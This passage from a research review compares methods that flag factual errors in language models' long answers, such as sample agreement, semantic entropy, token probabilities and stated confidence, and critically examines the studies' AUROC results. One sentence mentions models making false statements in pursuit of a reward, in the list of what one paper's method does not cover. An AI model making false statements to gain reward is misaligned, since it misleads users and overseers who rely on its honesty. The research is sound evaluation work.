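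| The same verdicts, using a real Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

The yes-or-no version achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over chance in detecting false sentences, but only a third in detecting invented ones. The tasks differ in more than one way, since detecting invented sentences also requires separating them from partly wrong ones. Still, some of the headline result probably comes from the 32 passages that were entirely made up. The bottom row also suggests this, because 20 samples were as useful as a paragraph from the real article for detecting false sentences, but much less useful for detecting invented sentences in mixed passages.

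Farquhar and colleagues published a smaller test in 2024. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, and the researchers labelled the 150 claims by hand, finding 45 false. A language model wrote six questions about each claim, and GPT-4 answered them after seeing only the part of the biography before the claim.

Semantic entropy over these answers had a higher AUROC than two baselines. The first was GPT-4's answer when asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The second was the share of yes replies when GPT-4 was shown its new answers as "brainstormed ideas" and asked ten times whether the original claim was true. Neither baseline compared the claim with further complete biographies, so the test doesn't show that asking questions is better than counting the sampled biographies that support a claim. The paper's AUROC of 0.79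 is an average over smaller models' sentence-length answers to trivia, science and maths questions, not a result for biographies.

Zhang and colleagues scored whole biographies instead of single claims. They used the 500 people in FActScore's set, labelled the claims with FActScore's automatic grader, and correlated each biography's consistency with its share of supported claims.

| Model | Claims supported | Correlation, LUQ | Correlation, SelfCheckGPT's classifier version |
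|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 0.604 | 0.531 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 0.713 | 0.651 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 55.7% | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | 0.776 | 0.756 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | 0.718 | 0.668 |

The two methods score a single sentence equivalently, so LUQ's lead probably comes from averaging over all the responses. It is a little odd that averaging helps predict the accuracy of one response, but the average is probably a steadier measure of how well the model knows the subject.

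Zhang and colleagues found that models wrote more accurate and more consistent biographies of people who appear often in Wikipedia. Much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may therefore reflect fame, which a reader could judge without sampling any answers. GPT-4 had the weakest correlation. It declined to answer 13% of the prompts, and most of its remaining biographies were both accurate and consistent, which left little variation to measure. On a second set of prompts, about diseases, the correlations were 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.71 for Yi.

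In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested their graph measures on single claims. Closeness centrality consistently beat the other centrality measures, but later tests only partly reproduced this advantage.

### Five newer models and two sets of prompts

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with five models and nearly all the methods above. They used the 500 biographies and added FactScore-STEM-Geo, a new set of 400 prompts for facts about 100 chemical elements, 100 scientific laws, 100 nerves in the human body and 100 mountains. Answers to the new prompts contained 25 to 32 claims on average, compared with 22 to 24 for the biographies. Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled all the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia.

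Each cell below gives the claim-level AUROC on biographies, then on FactScore-STEM-Geo. "Entailment" is the average probability that a sampled response entails the claim. The graph and question columns each show the best of several scores of that kind.

| Model | Entailment | Graph | Questions | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
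| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Llama-4 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.63 |

The best graph measure beat entailment in eight of the ten combinations of model and prompt set, but the two were never more than 0.01 apart. (The paper reports three wins for entailment in its text but two in its results table.) Picking the best of five graph measures after seeing the results gives the graph measures a small advantage, and they take three times as many comparisons as entailment. Bouchard and colleagues reasonably recommend entailment as the default.

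The choice of entailment score mattered more than the choice between entailment and graphs. On biographies, AUROC was 0.72 to 0.79 for plain entailment, 0.68 to 0.79 for contrasted entailment, and 0.63 to 0.73 for non-contradiction.

All the consistency scores did worse on FactScore-STEM-Geo, with similar results across its four categories. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC for entailment fell from 0.77 to 0.69, while that for stated confidence fell only from 0.64 to 0.62. Noisier truth labels alone can't explain this difference, because they would have moved both values towards 0.5 by the same proportion. I suspect fame explains part of it. FActScore's people range from very rare to very frequent in Wikipedia, so a score gets a higher pooled AUROC if it separates famous people from obscure ones. The elements and mountains are all well documented, which removes most of that advantage.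 Models may also repeat their errors more often on scientific topics.

#### Sentences

Scoring sentences worked less well, with the best AUROC for each model at about 0.65 to 0.72 on biographies and 0.57 to 0.67 on FactScore-STEM-Geo. No approach was clearly best. Comparing sentences with whole responses, matching them to the closest sampled sentence, and asking questions about them often gave AUROCs within a few hundredths of each other.

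Part of the gap between sentences and claims comes from errors in the labels. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it disagreed with Gemini on about 17% of sentences but only 9% of claims. If the two graders made independent errors at equal rates, correcting for them would shrink the average gap on biographies only from about 0.09 to 0.07.

Zhang and colleagues also found that LUQ worked better on claims than on sentences. In their tests, matching each sentence to its closest counterpart improved LUQ, but in Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies, it lowered LUQ's AUROC for every model, for instance from 0.65 to 0.56 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The studies used different classifiers, and matching would help more with a classifier that is less accurate on long texts.

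### Scores for whole answers

The next table shows how strongly an answer's score correlated with its share of true claims in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. Each cell gives the result on biographies, then on FactScore-STEM-Geo.

| Score | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim entailment | 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.23 | 0.70 / 0.09 |
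| Claim non-contradiction | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| Questions, non-contradiction | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.36 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
| Similarity of whole answers | 0.59 / 0.17 | 0.54 / −0.08 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.04 | 0.58 / −0.22 |

Entailment was clearly better than non-contradiction on biographies but worse for every model on FactScore-STEM-Geo, even though it ranked the individual claims in those answers better. For Llama-4, entailment's correlation fell from 0.70 on biographies to 0.09 on FactScore-STEM-Geo.

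Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging may compound the noise in weaker claim scores. Another possible reason is that average entailment falls when the samples mention different facts, as well as when they contradict an answer. For an obscure person, varied content is often a sign that the model is guessing. For a mountain with a very long Wikipedia article, a model might mention the first ascent in one answer and the geology in another, and be right both times. That kind of variation doesn't lower a non-contradiction score. Success on biographies is therefore a poor guide to other subjects, and someone who wants to rank whole answers should first test the score on the subjects they intend to use it for.

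### Adding questions to the support share

Fan and colleagues tested IUQ, which combines the share of samples that support a claim with the model's answers to questions about that claim. They used 50 people from FActScore's set and 50 topics from LongFact, and sampled five responses to each prompt at temperature 1 from each of six models, GPT-4o and five openly available ones. GPT-4o labelled the claims using Wikipedia passages. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models.

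| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Closeness | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Support share | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Token entropy of the answers to questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |

IUQ was best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on biographies, where closeness led by 0.001.

Fan and colleagues attribute the gain to IUQ's handling of stories that a model invents to fit an earlier mistake, but the evidence for this is mixed. IUQ treats a claim as more suspect when the previous one is suspect. Removing that step lowered the average AUROC on biographies only from 0.856 to 0.849 across the four models they tested, so most of the gain comes from the questions.

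They also tested a reversed version of IUQ, which checks the answers against later claims instead of earlier ones. On biographies it averaged 0.846, between the support share and IUQ, which they take as proof that the direction matters. But the normal version also compares the answers with the claim being scored, and the reversed version doesn't. A test that never compares the answer "civil engineer" with the claim "is an Irish architect" should do worse, whether it uses earlier or later claims. A fairer test would include the scored claim in both versions.

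The size of the gain is also less certain than the published intervals suggest. For GPT-4o's biographies, the correlation between IUQ's confidence and the truth labels was 0.378, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.402. An interval that narrow is justified only if the 4,759 claims are independent, but they are about only 50 people, with up to five responses about each. With about 95 claims per person, a correlation of 0.2 between the labels for the same person would make the interval roughly four times as wide. IUQ's lead across six models is some reassurance, although all six wrote about the same people.

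### Why the rankings differ

The studies appear to disagree about how well questions work, but most of the disagreement disappears when their comparisons are examined together. Questions worked well for Farquhar and colleagues, did poorly for Bouchard and colleagues, and improved the best existing scores for Fan and colleagues.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the question-based method with asking the model directly, while Bouchard and colleagues compared it with entailment. Both results can be true, because entailment also beat asking the model directly. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger claims and asked six questions about each, while Bouchard and colleagues asked only one.

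Like Bouchard and colleagues, Fan and colleagues found that entropy over the answers to questions trailed the support share, in their case by more than 0.12 on both datasets. IUQ does better because it adds questions to the support share, a combination that Bouchard and colleagues did not test. So there is decent evidence that adding questions to the support share helps, but much less that questions can replace it.

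Both later studies also found that closeness adds little. It scored 0.008 higher than the support share on Fan and colleagues' biographies and 0.009 lower on LongFact.

The average AUROCs are further apart, at 0.83 for the support share in one study and 0.77 for entailment in the other, but much of this gap is due to the choice of models. GPT-4o is the only model in both studies, and its biographies gave AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72. Qwen2, which only Fan and colleagues tested, reached 0.90.

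The tool used to judge support may matter more than any of these refinements. Fan and colleagues compared their support share with a baseline, Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score. Both measure how many samples support a claim, but Fan and colleagues used a large language model to judge support for the first and a small entailment classifier for the second. On biographies by the five open models, the support share averaged 0.85 and the frequency score 0.71. The implementations may differ in other ways, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap. Bouchard and colleagues used one small classifier throughout, and a better tool could raise their results or change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

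### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Users who can see token probabilities can score claims without the extra samples that consistency scores need, but the probability scores were much weaker on single claims. In Fan and colleagues' tests of the five open models, three scores based on the probabilities of a claim's tokens averaged 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 to 0.55 on LongFact, while the support share averaged 0.85 and 0.73 for the same models. The best of the three on biographies, claim-conditioned probability, is meant to separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording by considering the alternatives to each important token, but this helped only slightly.

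The comparison is closer for whole answers, at least for some models. Bouchard and colleagues used the average token probability, normalized for length. On biographies, its correlation with accuracy was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for entailment. When they correlated ranks instead of raw values, token probability was slightly ahead of entailment for GPT-4o, at 0.49 to 0.44. On FactScore-STEM-Geo, the two methods were about equal for both models.

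For both Gemini models, however, the correlation on biographies was about zero. These models reason before they answer. If a model has already chosen a birthplace in its reasoning, the final text may repeat it with high probability, whether it is right or wrong. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is correct, the same problem would affect token probabilities in reasoning models generally.

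To measure stated confidence, Bouchard and colleagues showed the model each claim and asked it to choose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". Entailment beat stated confidence for every model, by 0.10 to 0.17 on biographies and 0.04 to 0.09 on FactScore-STEM-Geo. Bouchard and colleagues rank stated confidence above questions. This holds for all five models on FactScore-STEM-Geo, but on biographies stated confidence has a clear advantage only for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4.

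For individual sentences, stated confidence sometimes predicted errors as well as consistency did. On FactScore-STEM-Geo, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama-4, while entailment, a measure of consistency, had 0.63 for both. A user who can't generate ten samples and only wants to check sentences about well-documented topics may do about as well by asking the model how confident it is.

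### What an AUROC of 0.75 means for a reader

Suppose an answer has 25 claims, 18 true and 7 false, which is about average for Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies. There are $18 \times 7 = 126$ pairs of a true and a false claim. An AUROC of 0.75 within this answer means that the true claim gets the higher score in about 94 of these pairs. On average, a false claim scores below 13 or 14 of the 18 true claims and above the other 4 or 5.

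Someone checking the answer would start with the lowest-scoring claims. The table shows estimates of how many of the seven errors they would find, assuming that the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.65 on biographies.

| Claims checked | Errors found in random order | AUROC 0.65 | AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
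| 10 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

When the AUROC is 0.75, a reader's first five checks find twice as many errors as five random checks would. This helps an editor who has only ten minutes, but it is much less useful to one who has to find every error, because the seventh and last error turns up only after about 18 checks on average, compared with 23 in random order. Any errors that appear in every sample will have the highest agreement scores, so the reader will reach them last and finding every error will take even longer.

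The published AUROCs near 0.75 also appear to be pooled across biographies, so a reader using agreement to check a single biography might catch fewer of its errors than they would expect from the table.

### Subjects, labels and models

Results on FactScore-STEM-Geo may not carry over to obscure subjects, because its subjects all have long Wikipedia articles. This requirement excluded most mountains but few of the 118 chemical elements. Fan and colleagues picked LongFact topics with their own Wikipedia articles, such as the International Monetary Fund and the Kepler space telescope, so their results have the same limitation.

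Only the two earliest tests, which covered GPT-3 and GPT-4, used human labels. All tests of later models relied on an automatic grader and Wikipedia, so true claims missing from an article could have raised or lowered the results. Fan and colleagues' grading prompt allowed the answer "not enough information", which could have kept such claims out of the test. However, they describe only "correct" and "incorrect" labels in their paper and don't explain how they counted the third answer.

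All these models are also older than the ones most people now use. The newest, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-4, came out in 2025. On biographies, the most accurate model had the weakest result in both Zhang and colleagues' and Bouchard and colleagues' tests, and GPT-4o had the lowest AUROC in Fan and colleagues' test. This pattern doesn't hold outside biographies. GPT-4o had the second-highest AUROC of the five models on FactScore-STEM-Geo and was in the middle of the six on LongFact.

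Label errors could produce some of this pattern, because they distort AUROC more when few claims are false. If a grader mislabels a random 10% of claims, a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure as about 0.73 for a model that is right 65% of the time and about 0.70 for one that is right 79% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o have roughly those accuracies on biographies, and their best measured AUROCs there were 0.78 and 0.73. Label errors of that size would explain about half of the gap between the two models. The rest may mean that agreement is a weaker signal for GPT-4o, but it could also be chance, since the comparison covers only two models and one set of people.

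## Results on science questions, structured tasks and other languages

Outside biographies, researchers usually avoid the labelling problem by choosing tasks with a known answer, such as exam questions, database queries and calculations. This gives them better truth labels, but most of these tests score a final answer or a whole output. Only one of the studies below scores claims in long prose, so the results are only indirect evidence about long factual text.

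### Final answers to science questions

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from 12 openly available models. The responses are long because the models reason step by step, but each score applies only to the final answer. The question sets range from school science exams and arithmetic word problems to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers took 250 questions from each set and sampled ten responses to every prompt.

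The researchers compared four scores. Only answer frequency, the share of the ten responses that reach the same final answer, uses agreement between samples. The other three are stated confidence, claim-conditioned probability, and P(True), which is the probability the model gives to the "true" option when asked whether its answer is true.

Answer frequency had the best calibration, and more frequent answers were more often correct on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. Harder question sets also produced more varied answers.

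However, the multiple-choice results make answer frequency look better than it is. Müller and colleagues turned each question into four prompts, one per option, and the model judged whether that option was correct. If eight of ten responses reject an option, those eight score 0.8, the other two score 0.2, and exactly one of the two groups is right. If responses that score 0.8 are right 90% of the time, responses that score 0.2 must be right 10% of the time, so the lower half of the calibration plot is just the upper half rotated 180 degrees. A model that rejected every option would also be right 75% of the time, because three of the four options are wrong.

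These prompts produced about 87% of the responses. The arithmetic questions are a better test because they allow many different wrong numbers, and answer frequency worked there too, which is reassuring.

The other scores did badly. Stated confidence had no meaningful relationship with accuracy in models without reasoning training. It did somewhat better in reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the hardest questions. This fits the good results for stated confidence in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, whose three models all reason before answering. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers from several models, whether the answers were right or wrong. Claim-conditioned probability failed because the researchers multiplied it over all the tokens in a response, so a 500-token response scores 0.007 even if every token scores 0.99.

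Müller and colleagues left out claim-level methods because splitting scientific answers often produced tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims, each needing its own checks. Their results therefore don't show whether agreement can find the faulty step in a long solution, and a response with a wrong step but a correct final number counts as correct.

### Whole answers, summaries and database queries

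Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the premise behind agreement scores more directly. They sampled 30 outputs per prompt and measured how similar each pair was, mostly by the share of words the two had in common. They then tested three versions of the hypothesis:

1. A correct output is more similar to the other correct outputs than an incorrect output is.
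2. Correct outputs are more similar to one another than incorrect outputs are to one another.
3. A correct output is more similar to all the other outputs than an incorrect output is.

Only the third is useful in practice, because the first two require knowing which outputs are correct. On average, all three held in each of the eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarization and turning questions into SQL database queries.

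An average over a whole dataset can hide failures on single questions, so Xiao and colleagues divided the questions into groups and ran a significance test on each group. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at least 60% of the groups passed the test for the third version only when each group had about five or more questions. Small groups have less data, which makes any test harder to pass. But larger groups also mix easy and hard questions, which can inflate the difference just as it can inflate a pooled AUROC.

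The score based on the third version is each output's average similarity to the others. The table shows this score's AUROC for whole outputs on the three datasets used to compare scores, with the better averaging method.

| Task | Outputs correct | Agreement | Average token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied passage | 62% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Trivia questions | 35% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
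| Database queries | 21% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Eccentricity, an earlier agreement score, has AUROCs of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31 in the comparison. AUROCs that far below 0.5 usually mean that the score was read backwards. Eccentricity measures how far an output is from the centre of the group, so a high value should mean low confidence. Reversing the score gives AUROCs of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, which is level with the new score on trivia and not far behind on the passage questions.

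The database result is the most convincing of the three because its labels are the most reliable. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. For the other tasks, an output counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference text. The agreement score also counts shared words, so the scores and labels may share the kind of bias that Santilli and colleagues warn about. For summaries, the threshold was low and word overlap is a poor measure of whether a summary is true, so the summary results are weak evidence about factual errors.

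The mix of sampling temperatures may also have raised the AUROC. Each set of 30 outputs contains five at each of six temperatures, from 0.25 to 1.5. Outputs at 1.5 are probably both less accurate and less like the rest, so agreement could partly reflect temperature. Xiao and colleagues found a smaller gap between correct and incorrect outputs when they sampled only at 0.25. They attribute this to the lower variety of those samples, which is also plausible. A user who draws every sample at one temperature would probably get a somewhat lower AUROC than the table shows.

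### Claims in long answers, and everyday conditions

Bakman and colleagues did score claims in long answers, in one part of their study of realistic conditions. They used 50 biography prompts and 50 LongFact prompts on wider topics, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and labelled the claims with SAFE's web search procedure. Their 19 methods include several based on agreement between samples, but the methods were designed for short answers. The researchers therefore tried three ways of applying them to a claim:

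- Treat the claim as the answer to the original prompt.
- Write a question that the claim answers, and treat the claim as the answer to that.
- Write the question, have the model answer it again, and score the new answer. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, give the claim the highest possible uncertainty.

The third approach worked best overall and the first worked worst. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always helped. The matching step in the third approach also catches false claims that the model contradicts every time it is asked about them. Some question-based scores rate these claims as certain.

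Even so, the methods were worse at ranking claims in long answers than short trivia answers, and worse on LongFact than on biographies. Bakman and colleagues did not test methods designed for long text, such as LUQ or the graph measures, so their results don't show whether asking questions works better than comparing claims with complete samples.

The rest of the study uses short answers to trivia and maths questions. Earlier conversation and spelling mistakes in the prompt had little effect on most methods. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation did more harm, particularly to scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Agreement scores were affected less than the others. This is a practical advantage because companies often put instructions about tone in their products' prompts, which users usually can't see.

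Bakman and colleagues also combined all the methods available for each model, using 100 labelled answers to put the scores on a common scale. For GPT-4o-mini on trivia, simple averaging raised PRR to 0.83, from 0.77 for the best single method, but for Llama on maths it lowered PRR from 0.72 to 0.62. Calibrating each score and fitting a weight for each method matched or beat the best single method for both models on both tasks.

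### Other languages

Models answer less accurately in languages with little training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether error detection is also worse in these languages. They had four Llama and Mistral models answer questions with short factual answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and multiple-choice questions in the same languages except Urdu.

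Two of their three detectors rely on sampling. One is the word-count version of SelfCheckGPT, and the other is a form of semantic entropy that also uses token probabilities. The third is a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The table gives averages over the four models for questions about capitals. The last three columns show how far each detector's AUROC differed from its AUROC in English.

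| Language | Answers correct | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | – | – | – |
| German | 64% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

These differences follow from the ratios that Datta and colleagues published, which divide the change in accuracy by the change in AUROC. The ratios ignore the direction of each change, so the table can't show whether AUROC went up or down for the two sampling methods.

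Datta and colleagues conclude that detection is much more stable across languages than accuracy is. For capitals, detection did change by less than accuracy. But accuracy can fall from 77% almost to zero, while a detector that starts at an AUROC of 0.65 can lose only 0.15 before it does no better than chance. By their ratio, a detector that performed at chance in every language would look perfectly stable. The sampling methods also did worse than the internal-state classifiers in all five languages, so their scores had less room to fall.

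Faulty labels probably explain some of the differences between languages. Datta and colleagues translated the capitals questions by machine, and about 90% of the translations they checked were right. Their rule for marking answers agreed with human judgement in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages. If 5% of labels are wrong at random in English and 12% in another language, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured in a balanced test as about 0.77 in English and 0.73 in the other language. Marking errors alone could therefore make the AUROC about 0.04 lower than in English.

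One clear advantage of sampling in other languages is that it needs no labelled training data. Classifiers trained on internal states from English text lost roughly 20% to 35% of their AUROC on the capitals questions when Datta and colleagues applied them to other languages. For long text, however, consistency scores also need software that can split an answer into claims and judge entailment in the language concerned, and tests on short answers don't cover either step.

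### SALT: long answers with exact labels

Amit and colleagues built SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark that needs no grader because a program can compute the complete answer to each task in advance. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The main results cover six tasks and more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Task | What the model has to write | Answers | Units | Units per answer |
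|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 | 29 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 | 13 |
| Logic | The truth values that follow from a set of formulas | 400 | 8,410 | 21 |
| DNA translation | The complementary DNA sequence | 300 | 28,972 | 97 |
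| Word collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |

A unit is the smallest part of an answer that has meaning by itself, such as one number in a matrix. It counts as correct only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position in the true answer. Amit and colleagues also score whole lines, such as a matrix row. They test only some of the models on two other tasks, mazes and grid puzzles.

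SALT's main comparison uses token probabilities and stated confidence. Amit and colleagues did not test agreement between samples. Their results show how hard it is to rank small units and how to measure this without label errors, but they do not show how well consistency scores would perform.

Token probabilities did better than stated confidence, but they ranked single units within a response poorly, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Label errors can't explain this poor ranking, though they might explain the weak results of token probabilities on biography claims.

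When Amit and colleagues pooled all the responses, whole lines were easier to rank than single units. On biographies, by contrast, consistency scores did better on claims than on sentences. Length may partly explain the difference. The best ranking score was the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which falls as a line gets longer, and a longer line also has more chances to contain an error. A baseline that scored lines by length alone would show how much length matters.

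Exact labels also depend on the matching rule. If a passage mentions an oak, an elm, an ash and a birch, and the model lists "oak ash birch", the rule marks "ash" and "birch" wrong because omitting the elm moved each of them forward one place. The model may reasonably have given both words a high probability. When Amit and colleagues tried a rule that allows for missing items, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. The weak ranking could therefore come partly from exact labels being stricter than a reader would be.

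#### How one error leads to another

Amit and colleagues also used SALT to test whether early errors cause later ones. In the DNA task, they changed earlier units in a model's own answer and had the model write the next unit again. Making correct units wrong lowered the chance of a correct next unit by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong units raised it by 12. The effect is striking because the correct next unit depends only on the input, not on the units before it.

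This could matter for the choice between token probabilities and sampling. A token's probability depends on everything the model has already written, including its mistakes, so it may stay high after an answer has gone wrong. A new sample starts without those mistakes, so agreement might catch errors that token probabilities miss. A researcher could test this on SALT by generating ten answers to each task, scoring every matrix entry by the share of other answers with the same number in that position, and computing AUROC within each response.

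#### Reasoning

Reasoning made the answers more accurate but the ranking worse. Amit and colleagues compared models trained to reason with otherwise matching models, and also prompted ordinary models to work step by step. In their main results, reasoning raised accuracy by 78% and lowered AUROC by 23%, both in relative terms. An appendix gives much smaller median drops in AUROC, of about 5% for models trained to reason, 2% for step-by-step prompting and 12% for the two together, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Starting from an AUROC of 0.70, a 23% drop would leave 0.54, barely better than chance, while a 5% drop would leave 0.67.

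The drop may also reflect which errors are left. If reasoning corrects the slips that low probabilities used to flag, the remaining errors will be those that were already harder to detect. AUROC could then fall even if their scores had not changed.

### Why results differ between tasks

Wrong answers are more likely to agree by chance when there are few possible answers. Two random guesses agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only a tenth of the time when there are ten equally likely years to choose from.

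In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) found results that partly fit this, using short answers from a small Llama model. They compared the confidence the model stated for a single answer with a version weighted by agreement among five separately sampled answers. The weighting raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.74 on maths problems and from 0.57 to 0.75 on questions about a passage, but lowered it slightly on yes-or-no questions, from 0.65 to 0.64. The trivia result does not fit, because AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69, even though trivia questions allow many wrong answers.

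Long prose has the opposite problem, since two samples can differ because they mention different true facts.

A high error rate alone doesn't seem to stop agreement from ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, 79% of the database queries were wrong, and agreement still had an AUROC of 0.76. The kind of error may matter more, since an arithmetic slip will often give a different result on the next attempt, while a model may repeat a false belief it learned in training. Xiao and colleagues found that agreement separated correct from incorrect queries less clearly for a model fine-tuned on database queries than for one shown only a few examples. They suggest that fine-tuning makes the wrong outputs less varied.

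The ranking of methods can also change from study to study, even on the same questions. On TriviaQA, agreement did better than token probability in Xiao and colleagues' tests (0.80 to 0.74) but worse in Hobelsberger and colleagues' tests (0.79 to 0.84). The studies used different models and summarized the token probabilities differently. Hobelsberger and colleagues also tested agreement on one set of answers, 51% of them correct, and token probability on another, 61% of them correct.

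Exam questions are the closest these tests come to specialist advice, but they have one agreed answer. A long medical or legal answer may depend on the patient's history or the country's law. If the prompt leaves these out, two samples can assume different cases and give different advice that is correct for each. A low agreement score would then indicate a vague prompt rather than a factual error.

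Xiao and colleagues' highest AUROC, 0.85, came from questions about a passage supplied to every sample. In this setting, low agreement can reveal that the model has trouble reading the passage, but if the passage itself is wrong, samples that follow it faithfully will all repeat the error. When a system runs a new search for each sample, the samples may disagree only because they used different pages.

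## Errors the model repeats and truths it rarely states

Consistency scoring is based on the assumption that true claims recur across a model's samples and false ones vary. But all five samples about Elsbeth Marrane include the false claim that she directed the Antwerp garden, and only two mention the flora she published.

### Arbitrary errors and learned ones

Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", which they call confabulations. A claim is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes correctly named the KRAS G12C mutation and sometimes incorrectly named G12D.

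"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad training data, such as common misconceptions. It also excludes false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. According to the paper, the method "does not guarantee factuality".

Farquhar and colleagues counted every kind of error in their tests, not only arbitrary ones, so they describe their AUROCs as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors. The figure for all errors is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true. They also argue that arbitrary errors must be a major category, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. This is fairly weak evidence, since the classifier may have been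 poor at detecting any kind.

### How often models repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured repeated errors directly, using short answers to trivia and school science questions. For each question, they generated one answer from each model at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a repeated error only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, which they tested by checking whether the answers entailed each other.

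In one study of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models. For each model and question set, they built one test with only repeated errors and another with the same number of varying errors. Both tests had the same number of correct answers. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

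| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of repeated errors. These errors don't vary between samples, so a measure of variation can at best tie them with correct answers. The score falls below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary. The other rows are more informative because nothing in the definition required those detectors to do worse.

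*The Detectability Gap* (2026) addresses this circularity by using two measures separate from the agreement that defines the group. Across 12 settings, confidently repeated errors were still harder to detect. Whether a prompt produced such an error also depended on the model.

The number of repeated errors also depends on temperature, because guesses vary less at low temperatures. Tan and colleagues would probably have counted fewer repeated errors at the higher temperature that most tests on biographies use.

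Other studies define the group differently. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls repeated errors "stubborn hallucinations". *HACK* (2025) considers only wrong answers about facts that the model knows, and reports that 9% to 43% of these came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A detector that relies on signs of uncertainty misses both high-certainty errors and repeated ones, though high certainty isn't quite the same as repetition.

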